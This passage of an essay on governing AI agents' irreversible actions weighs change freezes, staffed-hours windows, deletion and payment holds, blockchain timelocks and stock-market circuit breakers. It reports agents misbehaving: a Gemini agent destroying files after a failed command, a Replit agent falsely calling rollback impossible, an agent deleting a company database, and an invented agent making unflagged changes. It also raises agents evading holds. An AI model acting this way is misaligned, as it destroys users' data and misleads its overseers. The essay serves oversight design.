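Older research does link larger changes to faults. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?*, traced bug fixes in two open-source projects back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. In Eclipse, a programming tool, those changes touched 7.5 files on average, and the others 2.6. But size is a crude guide to risk, since a one-line command from an agent can erase a database. At Amazon Prime Video, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*,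 found that code complexity predicted incidents much better than the number of lines changed.

Kurup and colleagues wanted an alternative to the change freezes that Prime Video uses during live sports. A freeze blocks every change, although only about 5% of changes lead to a recorded incident. On 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents, their best model would have flagged about 127, including about 117 of the faulty ones, and missed the other 32 or so faulty changes. The model is meant to send risky changes to a person for review, and the team has tested it only on past changes.

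Meta has used a similar approach in production. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes a winter holiday period in which the company held back only the riskiest 16% of code changes. Engineers could release a held change by justifying it, and did so for about a third of them. Compared with the previous year, 42% more changes went in and outages fell by 52%, so outages per change fell by about two thirds. Meta (2025) reports that during a major partner event in 2024, its engineers made more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact".

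This is the best evidence that a company can relax a freeze without more outages, but Meta is judging its own system, and other things may have changed between the two winters. Meta's earlier freeze was also partial. It let most changes through and held back those that touched files Meta's experts considered important. In a test on past data, the earlier rules would have caught 38% of the changes that caused outages, and the new model would have caught 61% while holding back the same number of changes.

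Meta also still treats weekends differently. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a paper by its engineers, describes a weekend setting that holds back the 5% of changes rated riskiest. At that setting, the company's standard model caught 18.7% of outage-causing changes, and a newer language model caught 1.4 times as many, or about 26%. Holding back 5% at random would catch 5%, so the models help, but most outage-causing changes would still go out at the weekend.

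Fong Jones (2026) reports in *Scaling from 30 to 70 PRs a day* that Honeycomb makes 12 to 14 releases a day, roughly one an hour. Together they carry about 70 changes, of which one to three need reversing or reworking. A fault usually lasts less than an hour because the next release soon follows. Riskier work by agents goes out behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for chosen users and off again without another release. But this schedule leaves around ten hours of the day without a release, so on these figures even Honeycomb does not release much at night.

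### Faults by hour and weekday

If changes made at night contained more faults, that would be a separate reason to avoid acting at night. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam looked for this pattern in three large open-source projects in *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*. For each change described as a fix, they found who had last edited the corrected lines and the local time of that edit. The table gives the share of changes that later needed fixing.

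| Project | All hours | Midnight to 4 a.m. | 8 a.m. to noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 25.6% | 29.4% | 22.6% |
| PostgreSQL database | 24.3% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
| Xorg display server | 20.3% | 24.1% | 18.0% |

Late-night changes were worse and morning changes better in all three, though the differences are only a few percentage points. The method also counts as fixes some changes that only adapted sound code to new requirements. The weekday matters less. Śliwerski and colleagues found that Friday's changes were slightly more likely to need fixing (12.2% in Eclipse, against an average of 11.4%). Eyolfson and colleagues found only small differences between weekdays, and these varied by project.

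These findings probably don't carry over to agents. Eyolfson and colleagues don't say why late-night changes are worse, but tiredness is an obvious possible cause, and models don't get tired. An agent could still make a mistake if a tired person gave it careless instructions. The data also record when a developer saved a change, which may be days before anyone released it. The findings therefore give little reason to stop an agent from working at night, but they don't weaken the case for staffed hours, which is based on response times.

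### Agents that work through the night

Companies that sell or use agents often cite overnight work that a person reviews in the morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Auto mode, now the default, uses a classifier to block actions that look harmful instead of asking the user to approve each one. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting after it stopped at 5 a.m.

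A pull request is a proposed code change that waits for somebody to accept it, so the agent could work for seven hours without putting anything into live use. A staffed-hours rule would also have allowed this work.

Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, which makes the customers' own restrictions more telling. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An engineer at the software company Gusto weighed the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure to check each action by hand.

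Repair agents are a better test, because they change live systems while people sleep. In *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, published in TechRadar, Markus Nispel, an executive at the network-equipment company Extreme Networks, imagines two of them. At 2 a.m., one agent finds a faulty network setting, confirms that its repair falls within set limits and makes it. A person reads a full record in the morning. At another company, an agent built in-house makes a similar repair at 4 a.m., but it also makes three broader changes that nobody notices, because nothing required it to flag them. Nispel argues that the controls matter more than the hour. But both stories are invented, and his company has an interest in selling automated networks. In the second story, the unwanted changes also stay live at least until morning because nobody was there to question them.

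Others argue that there is no realistic alternative. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, who said of its automated processes, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." This is a strong objection to having humans approve every action, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only irreversible actions. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample, an organisation whose agents made 10,000 calls a day would have about 80 to schedule or review, which a small team could manage. At a million calls a day it would have 8,000, and Maybury's objection would be reasonable. At the same conference, Diya Jolly of the accounting-software company Xero suggested a different limit, saying that agents can go far on their own when the right answer is clear and testable, but that decisions involving judgement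 are hard to leave to them.

### Where the hour still affects automatic checks

Automatic checks can work less well at night. Brooker (2022), in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, points out that faults appear when a system is doing work, so waiting for them achieves nothing if nobody is using the system. Brooker wrote AWS's internal guidance on this subject, but the post gives only his own views.

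Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders an hour by day and 500 at night, and a new version breaks one order in 200. By day, the one box handles 1,000 orders an hour, and about five fail. At night it handles 50, and there is a 78% chance that none of them fail (0.995⁵⁰). The release would then move on to more customers with its fault undetected. AWS guards against this by also requiring a minimum amount of activity, such as 100 requests to a particular function, before the wait can end. The check then works at any hour, but a release takes longer at night.

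Some faults also leave work that only people can do, so AWS keeps its time windows even though it has automatic checks and rollback. Brooker considers both sides of the argument about Friday bans reasonable, since a ban may hide poor testing but also avoids slow weekend repairs.

### What rollback cannot restore

Rollback replaces the faulty version of a program but does not undo what that version did. If the new checkout had charged customers twice, restoring the old one would stop further double charges, but the shop would still have refunds to make. Brooker explains that once a system has corrupted, lost or leaked data, "no amount of rolling back is going to fix the problem". AWS's sample checklist for code reviewers therefore includes checking, before release, whether a change can be rolled back without trouble.

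The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 shows how much longer it can take to repair the damage from a faulty update than to withdraw it. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, the security company sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its protective software, which began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of those that had crashed could not start up properly to receive the correction. Technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, often one machine at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, and some organisations took days to recover.

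Supporters of automatic checks can fairly say that CrowdStrike had not used the full method. It sent this type of update to all its customers at once, and promised afterwards to release such updates in stages. A first stage of a few thousand machines would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. The failure therefore supports staged release and shows the risk of relying on rollback alone.

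The likely effect of a staffed-hours rule is harder to judge. The update went out shortly after 11 p.m. on Thursday in Texas, where CrowdStrike has its headquarters, and on Friday afternoon in Sydney. If CrowdStrike had released it on a weekday morning and its engineers had withdrawn it within 20 minutes, fewer machines might have received it. But customers' technicians around the world had to do most of the repairs, and they would not all have been at work at any one hour.

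Spare equipment also doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the equipment it backs up. In Brooker's example, a computer that is down one month a year is available about 92% of the time. With two such computers, at least one is working 99.3% of the time if they fail independently, but only 92% if they always fail together. An update installed on both computers at once can make them fail together, and an agent with access to both a database and its backups can damage both.

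### Making an agent's actions reversible

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a form of rollback called "reversible execution", in which a separate program that the agent can't alter saves the affected data before the agent does anything destructive. The system can then restore the data if a check fails. Before an agent deletes a folder, for example, the system would copy its contents somewhere the agent can't reach.

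An agent that has misunderstood the state of a system may be unable to repair it, or may wrongly declare it beyond repair. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini coding agent to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one while trying to move them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. In the Replit case, the agent told the user that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his database. Vanlightly therefore recommends recovery tools that don't depend on the agent, such as a log of every operation, older versions of the data, and backups that the agent cannot change.

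Agents can also use a small first stage. An agent with 5,000 refunds to make could send 50, wait for complaints or errors, and then continue. This works when there are many actions and problems show up quickly. A single large bank transfer can't be staged or rolled back, so these methods offer little protection for it at any hour.

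## The case for holding each action open to cancellation

A bank can delay a transfer that it could not reverse afterwards. Under the third position, the agent can order the transfer at three in the morning, but it becomes final only after people have had time to cancel it. People respond no faster under such a hold, but a slow response can still stop the transfer.

If nobody answers, an approval gate stops the action, whereas a hold lets it go ahead, so people have to deal only with the actions they object to. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling agents, describes a "hold" that treats silence as rejection, so it is an approval gate in the sense used here. The better default depends on whether it is worse to send a bad payment that nobody looked at or to fail to send a good one.

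### Deferred deletion

If a company deletes the key to its encrypted data, it usually can never read that data again. AWS therefore requires customers to set a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before a key is deleted, with 30 as the default, and they can cancel the deletion at any time before the period ends.

AWS also disables the key as soon as the wait begins. If a forgotten program still needs the key, the program fails while the customer can still restore the key, and the customer can set an alarm for any attempt to use it. The wait therefore tests the deletion as well as delaying it. But if an agent schedules the deletion of a busy key at three in the morning, programs may fail from that night until somebody cancels. The test can also miss some uses of keys that come in pairs, with a public key that encrypts data and a private key that decrypts it. AWS warns that people with a copy of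 the public key can keep encrypting data outside its systems, where no alarm will detect them, and that nobody will be able to read that data once the private key is gone.

Railway, a cloud-hosting company, gives its customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when a customer deletes a storage volume:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator.
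2. It records when the deletion will become permanent and emails the project's administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to pass.
4. It then either restores the volume or erases it from the disk.

Until 2026 this hold covered deletions made on Railway's website but not those made through its API, which programs use. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for help with a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour hold to the API, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The code that Abdelwahab published also deleted a volume immediately if the request lacked certain details, such as who had made it. A safer design would hold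 such requests.

Held deletions can confuse whoever ordered them. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, saw the volumes still listed, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake, or look for a way to delete the data without a hold. The tool should therefore return a message stating that the deletion is scheduled and when it will take effect.

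### Payment holds

British banks normally have to pass a payment on by the end of the next business day. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), as amended in October 2024, a bank may take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the payment by fraud or dishonesty. The delay can last only as long as the bank needs to make enquiries, and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order. By the end of the first business day, the bank must normally tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from them. An unusual payment isn't enough on its own to justify a delay, but *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, treats it as a reason to start asking questions.

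Singapore's seven largest retail banks apply a numerical trigger to personal accounts holding at least S$50,000, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025). If a transfer would bring the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half its balance, the bank either rejects that transfer and any later ones or holds them for 24 hours. Suppose somebody takes S$30,000 from an account of S$80,000 and then tries to take another S$15,000. The bank would reject or hold the second transfer, but the first would already have gone through. A similar rule would limit an agent that was draining an account, but it might never catch one that paid the wrong supplier once.

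The bank immediately notifies the customer of the hold through the app or website they used for the transfer. If they do nothing, the bank releases the money after 24 hours. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) adds that customers cannot approve a recipient in advance, although regular payments and many bills are exempt. An organisation could likewise exempt an agent's routine payments, as long as the agent cannot add to the list of exemptions.

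### Timelocks

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. People who hold a service's tokens vote on changes to its program. A timelock makes each approved change wait in public view before it takes effect.

In 2019, Compound, a service for lending and borrowing digital currency, adopted a mandatory delay for changes to its system. OpenZeppelin (2019), a security firm that audited the design, explains that every change had to wait at least two days so that users who distrusted it could withdraw their money first. After the auditors pointed out that a mistyped delay could freeze the system, Compound capped the delay at 30 days.

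MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency called DAI, has a similar delay. According to *GSM Pause Delay*, a copy of its manual, the length is chosen mainly to give token holders time to gather enough votes to cancel a malicious change. Token holders have disagreed about how much time they need. MakerDAO's poll *Increase the GSM Delay to 48 Hours* (2023) proposed raising the delay from 16 hours back to 48, and another poll a year later proposed raising it from 16 hours to 30 (MakerDAO, 2024).

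Anyone who wants to shorten MakerDAO's delay must first wait out the existing one. Agents need a similar restriction, since an agent that could shorten its own hold could effectively remove it. AWS lets administrators limit the waiting periods a caller may choose (*ScheduleKeyDeletion*).

### Counting the hold in staffed hours

A 24-hour hold can expire before anyone is at work to catch a mistake. If an agent orders a payment at 18:00 on a Friday, for example, the hold ends at 18:00 on Saturday. The table compares holds that start at that time on Friday in an office staffed from nine to five, Monday to Friday.

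| Length of hold | When it ends | Staffed hours it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Saturday 18:00 | 0 |
| 48 hours | Sunday 18:00 | 0 |
| 72 hours | Monday 18:00 | 8 |
| 8 staffed hours | Monday 17:00 | 8 |

Any 24-hour hold that starts between 17:00 on Friday and 09:00 on Sunday runs out before staff return to work. That period is 40 of the week's 168 hours, so an agent working at a steady pace would order nearly a quarter of its actions during it. For a 48-hour hold, the share is about a tenth.

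In an ordinary week, a 72-hour hold always includes at least eight staffed hours, but if Monday is a public holiday, a hold that begins on Friday evening includes none. A 72-hour hold is also needlessly long at other times, because an action ordered at nine on Monday morning would wait until Thursday. A hold of eight staffed hours would end on Monday afternoon, and would take longer only when people were away.

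The hold is long enough if it includes more staffed time than people need to respond. When many actions are waiting, noticing a faulty one can take most of the response time. If agents order 80 irreversible actions a day and each takes six minutes to review, one person needs eight hours to review them all. With twice as many actions, half would take effect without review, and a longer hold wouldn't solve the problem because the backlog would grow every day.

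Ending the hold at 17:00 on Monday also means that the payment becomes final just as the staff go home, so nobody is there to start the recovery if something goes wrong. It would be better to release the action on Tuesday morning, which combines the hold with an action window. MakerDAO's developers can already do this with their code library, *dss-exec-lib*, which has an optional "office hours" limit on when an approved change can take effect.

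The time allowed for cancelling should depend on when the person who can cancel is available. The British rule relies on bank staff making enquiries and counts business days, so a bank that receives a payment order on a Friday can delay it until the end of the following Thursday. Singapore's 24 hours run through the weekend, which is more reasonable than it would be if office staff had to cancel, because the customer can do it and probably has a phone to hand on a Saturday.

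### Notice and the means to cancel

If nobody knows about a held action, the hold only delays the harm. The notice should include what the agent ordered, when it becomes permanent and how to cancel it. Railway's email contains a link that restores the volume, so an administrator doesn't have to find the right page first. An agent that manages the mailbox could archive the warning, so the notice should go somewhere the agent can't alter.

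People must also be able to cancel from wherever they are. The Meta director could not stop her agent from her phone. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none reliably prevented actions from taking effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout. The hold therefore needs to run outside the agent's own software.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Cordon*. It keeps an agent's outgoing messages and requests in an outbox, makes its file changes on a provisional copy, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In one of their examples, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key. In the researchers' tests, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks before they did harm, while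 methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Cordon holds the outbox until its check finishes rather than for a set time, but an organisation could hold the contents until staff had seen them. Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it.

Some timelocks give people time to notice a fault but no way to stop it. OpenZeppelin (2023) found that nobody could cancel a change waiting in one of Compound's newer timelocks. Compound replied that this was deliberate, because each change had already passed through an earlier timelock where cancellation was possible. Anyone who first noticed a fault during the second wait would be unable to stop it from taking effect.

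### The Compound error of 2021

The main counterexample comes from Compound itself, which rewards its users with a token called COMP. No AI agent was involved. Proposal 62, which was meant to change how Compound divided these rewards between lenders and borrowers, took effect on 29 September 2021. It contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. Within hours, they had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*.

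Compound's developers knew about the problem that night but could not change the program themselves. Any fix had to go through the same procedure as an ordinary change, which took at least seven days: two of review and three of voting, as Compound describes, and then two in the timelock. Blockworks explains that the procedure was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code.

Within hours, a community member submitted Proposal 63, a stopgap that would have switched off COMP rewards until there was a lasting fix. Voters supported it, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collected COMP automatically. A more careful fix, Proposal 64, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021).

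Meanwhile, the loss grew. CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M Bug Fixed but Two-Day Wait Remains* reported that by 3 October users had claimed 354,000 COMP, more than twice the amount reported in the first hours, but had returned 117,000 of it. *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (Morris, 2021) describes how Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, could only plead with recipients to return the money and threaten those who refused. In mid-October about 200,000 COMP was still missing, worth about $60 million at the price implied by Leshner's estimate of the amount at risk.

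In the Compound design that OpenZeppelin audited in 2019, a "pause guardian" could immediately suspend borrowing, transfers and some other functions, but not reward claims.

The delay also failed at its original purpose. Proposal 62 went through the review, the vote and the timelock, and nobody voted against it. People had a week to find the bug and didn't. A hold gives people time to look, but somebody still has to run the change on a test copy or read it closely enough to see what it will do.

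### Making it faster to stop than to start

Defenders of holds conclude that stopping should be faster than starting. A new action should wait, but cancelling it or pausing something already causing harm should take effect at once. Restarting after a pause should be slow. MakerDAO follows this rule by exempting cancellations and emergency shutdown from its delay. Compound's pause guardian could suspend a function instantly, but only a change that went through the timelock could turn it back on.

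Compound needed the power to pause reward claims in 2021, because the faulty change had already taken effect and it was too late to cancel it. Handing out rewards probably seemed less dangerous than lending. An organisation that uses agents should therefore check that its staff can immediately stop each kind of action an agent can take, including those that seem harmless.

This rule gives considerable power to whoever can stop actions. OpenZeppelin pointed out that a dishonest guardian of Compound could make risky bets and then, if the market turned, suspend the seizure of their own collateral. In the first draft of the design, a guardian could also obstruct the appointment of a successor, but Compound corrected this. OpenZeppelin (2020) reported that in a later version the guardian could cancel any proposal that had not yet taken effect. Such a guardian could block every reform, including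 their own removal.

Designers can limit this power. Compound's pause guardian could not stop users from withdrawing money or repaying loans. According to Tally, the group that can now cancel malicious proposals at Compound holds that power only for a limited period, and token holders must vote to renew it. MakerDAO's manual set a threshold of 50,000 tokens for triggering an emergency shutdown, so a small holder could not trigger one alone.

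In a company that uses agents, any trained person on duty could be allowed to cancel a held action, with a record of who cancelled it and why. A wrong cancellation usually does little harm, since the agent can order the action again. But cancelling payroll on the last day of the month could harm every employee, so a second person should be able to reverse a cancellation quickly when the action has a deadline.

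### Actions that a hold cannot protect

An organisation can keep a deleted file recoverable for a month, but it can't take back a secret after disclosing it. It can hold the message containing the secret in an outbox, where someone can cancel it only until it is sent.

A disclosure can also be hard to recognise in time to hold it. When an agent requests a web page, the address can carry private data to whoever runs the site, even though the agent seems only to be reading. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 recorded runs in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for anything that writes or sends data would have stopped that action in 18 of them. A rule that also covered web requests made after the agent had read data would have stopped it in all 29, and would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

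Holding a trade changes the action itself if the price moves in the meantime. If an agent orders shares at £10 on Friday evening, they may cost £11 when the hold ends on Monday. A price limit would prevent the agent from overpaying, but the trade might then never happen. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers* reports that when Singapore introduced its payment holds, banks' customers were told to plan share purchases in advance. In Britain, a bank that delays a payment must refund the resulting interest and charges, but the FCA says this does not cover an investment the customer missed.

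Some held payments cause trouble because the recipient can't see them. Firms told the FCA that a shop might assume a delayed payment had been cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. An agent that has ordered a held payment should therefore tell the supplier that the money is pending and when to expect it. Protective actions should be exempt from holds, as they are from action windows.

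## The case for automatic halts, as in stock markets

Under the fourth position, an agent's actions take effect immediately, at any hour, and software stops the agent when something measurable goes wrong. People can then work out what happened while the agent does no further harm. This avoids delaying every action to catch a few bad ones, as a hold does.

Suppose an agent starts sending £20 refunds to the wrong customers 30 times a minute, which costs £600 a minute. The loss would reach £6,000 by day, when the team takes ten minutes to respond, and £54,000 at night, when it takes ninety. A circuit breaker that stops the agent once its refunds reach £2,000 in an hour would limit the loss to about £2,000 at any time of day. A breaker therefore removes most of the reason to wait for staffed hours when the harm is something software can count.

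Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, so they have decades of experience with setting thresholds and with how people act when they expect a halt.

### Market-wide circuit breakers

US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close. The rules appear in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, wrote with advisers from trading firms.

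| Fall from previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. After a halt, exchanges reopen trading in each share with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price.

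The exchanges took more than 20 years to arrive at these numbers. They introduced the first breakers after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The thresholds were set in points, at 250 and 400, which at first meant falls of 12% and 19%. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that a fall of only 4.54% triggered a half-hour halt. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, concluded that the thresholds were far too low, since the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

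The exchanges then chose thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which proved too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes, then rebounded within minutes, without triggering a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the lowest threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. The present thresholds date from 2012.

An organisation setting limits for its agents should expect its first limits to be wrong too. Where it can, it should express them as a share of normal activity, because a limit of 500 deletions a day may be generous for a small business and too tight once the business has grown.

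### Price bands for single shares

During the flash crash, some shares fell much further than the market, a few to one cent. The exchanges responded with a five-minute halt for any share that moved 10% within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), the rule halted large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of erroneous trades, and the auctions that reopened trading worked poorly.

In 2013 the exchanges began replacing these halts with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades at extreme prices. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) reproduces the rules. For most large companies' shares, nobody may trade more than 5% above or below a reference price, the average over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the limit is 10%. These limits move only when the average has changed by at least 1%, and then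 stay in place for at least 30 seconds.

Suppose a large company's reference price is $100, so its shares can trade between $95 and $105:

1. At 11:00:00, heavy selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $95. Nobody may sell for less.
2. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. If the five-minute average is then $98, the band moves to between $93.10 and $102.90.
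3. If some of those shares are still on offer at 11:00:15, the company's main exchange must pause trading for five minutes.
4. At about 11:05:15 the exchange tries to reopen trading with an auction. If the auction price is $90, the new band runs from $85.50 to $94.50.

So a mistaken order to sell at one cent can't go through at that price, but shares in a company that has really lost value can keep falling in steps, which gives buyers time to arrive.

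Because the band follows the price, it catches fast falls but misses slow ones. A share that lost 0.5% every minute would stay within about 2.5% of its reference price and never touch the band, yet be down 26% after an hour. The market-wide breaker measures the total fall since the previous day, so it would catch a slow decline that affected the whole market.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker did not trigger again until March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 set it off four times in ten days, each time after the index had fallen 7%.

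| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

On all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, but it never reached the 13% threshold. The MWCB Working Group found that trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly, and that every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Volatility then fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm".

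However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and prices might have settled without the halts. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, before many shares had an opening price. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares how trading changed around the same four halts. Immediately after reopening, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But the halts also increased trading and drew buyers to the worst-hit shares, and the study concludes that on balance they helped to stabilise the market.

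Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is more sceptical. Chen told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were no obvious signs of malfunction as the index approached the threshold, and that the market "probably would have been fine" without the halts. The evidence from March 2020 therefore shows more clearly that short halts did little damage than that the market needed them.

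Even these automatic halts relied partly on people. Staff at the New York Stock Exchange anticipated each halt and opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. CME, the exchange for S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the index), did not receive the automatic halt signal, so its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute after each breach. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades made after the halts. A circuit breaker for agents could fail in the same way if it blocked the payment system but not a separate refund tool.

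### China's breaker of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the breaker's first day, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the breaker that night.

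*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* examines both days and finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. Individual investors do most of the trading in China, so the same breaker might have worked differently in a market dominated by large institutions.

The thresholds were probably part of the problem. Chen told Vereckey that a threshold should depend on how much a market normally moves, and Chinese shares move more than American ones, so a 5% threshold was tighter in China than it would be in the US. China's two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. Similarly, according to the MWCB Working Group, many observers of the US halts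 of 1997 believed that the low thresholds, the short distance between them and the threat of closing for the day may have encouraged people to sell when trading resumed.

### The magnet effect

As prices approach the threshold for a halt, the prospect of the halt makes them fall faster, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so when one looks likely, they become less willing to hold shares, and some sell early. The price has to drop to attract buyers, which brings the market closer to the threshold and makes a halt even more likely.

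Real halts are too rare to test this directly, so the researchers used S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 to study how trading changed as the market approached the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, prices swung more widely, and this increase accelerated near the threshold. Large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. These results fit the model, but bad news tends to make prices swing more in any falling market, so it is difficult to tell how much the threshold added.

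*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) suggests that price limits on individual shares and market-wide halts can reinforce each other. In a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse, the pull of those limits on prices grew when a market-wide halt was more likely. On one measure, the pull was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of the threshold for a halt.

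The exchanges dispute that their thresholds attract prices. The MWCB Working Group points out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 but reversed before reaching the 7% threshold, and that its fall on 16 March stopped short of the 13% threshold. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March halts rather than rush to sell. Both bodies have an interest in the answer and relied on evidence from only a few days.

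These findings may be compatible. Being unable to sell for 15 minutes harms an investor much less than being unable to sell until tomorrow, so investors have little reason to rush to sell before a short halt if the next threshold is far away. Under both China's breaker and the American one of 1997, a small further fall would close the market for the day. The working group drew no conclusion about a magnet effect near 20%, the only threshold that now closes the US market for the day, because the index has never come close enough to test for one.

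Halts also have a drawback when there is no panic. Winkelmann (2025), who also studied S&P 500 futures, argues that the appeal of simple, transparent rules must be weighed against the delay before prices reflect real news. In Chen and colleagues' model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, with better results when they are speculating irrationally than when they have sound reasons to trade.

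Changing what triggers the halt might help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a model that a halt triggered by the size of price swings rather than by the price itself weakens the magnet effect. Chen similarly advises regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly.

### Overnight trading from December 2026

US exchanges begin overnight trading at 9 p.m. Eastern Time on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). They will open 23 hours a day, five days a week, and close for an hour at 8 p.m. for maintenance. Until now only private trading venues and some brokers have offered night trading, which made up 0.8% of all trading between April and June 2026.

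Night trading is a close parallel to the question about agents, because with fewer people trading, a mistaken order can move a price further before anyone trades against it. The SEC let exchanges open overnight rather than keep them closed, and on 5 August 2026 it approved temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

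The overnight bands differ from the daytime ones in almost every respect. The table compares them for a large company's share.

| | Regular trading day | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 5% either side | At least 20% either side |
| Reference price | Average of the last five minutes | Official close and last sale as of 7:45 p.m. |
| Movement | Follows the price | Fixed all night |
| Pause at the limit | Automatic after 15 seconds | None, but the main exchange may order a halt |
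| Reopening | Auction after five minutes | Not before 4 a.m. |

The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two reference prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a share closes at $100 and rises to $110 by 7:45 p.m. on good results, it can trade overnight between $80 and $132. Using two prices allows for news that arrives after the close. For shares that close at $1 or more, each limit must also be at least $3 from the reference price. A $10 share can therefore fall to $7, and a $3 share effectively has no lower limit.

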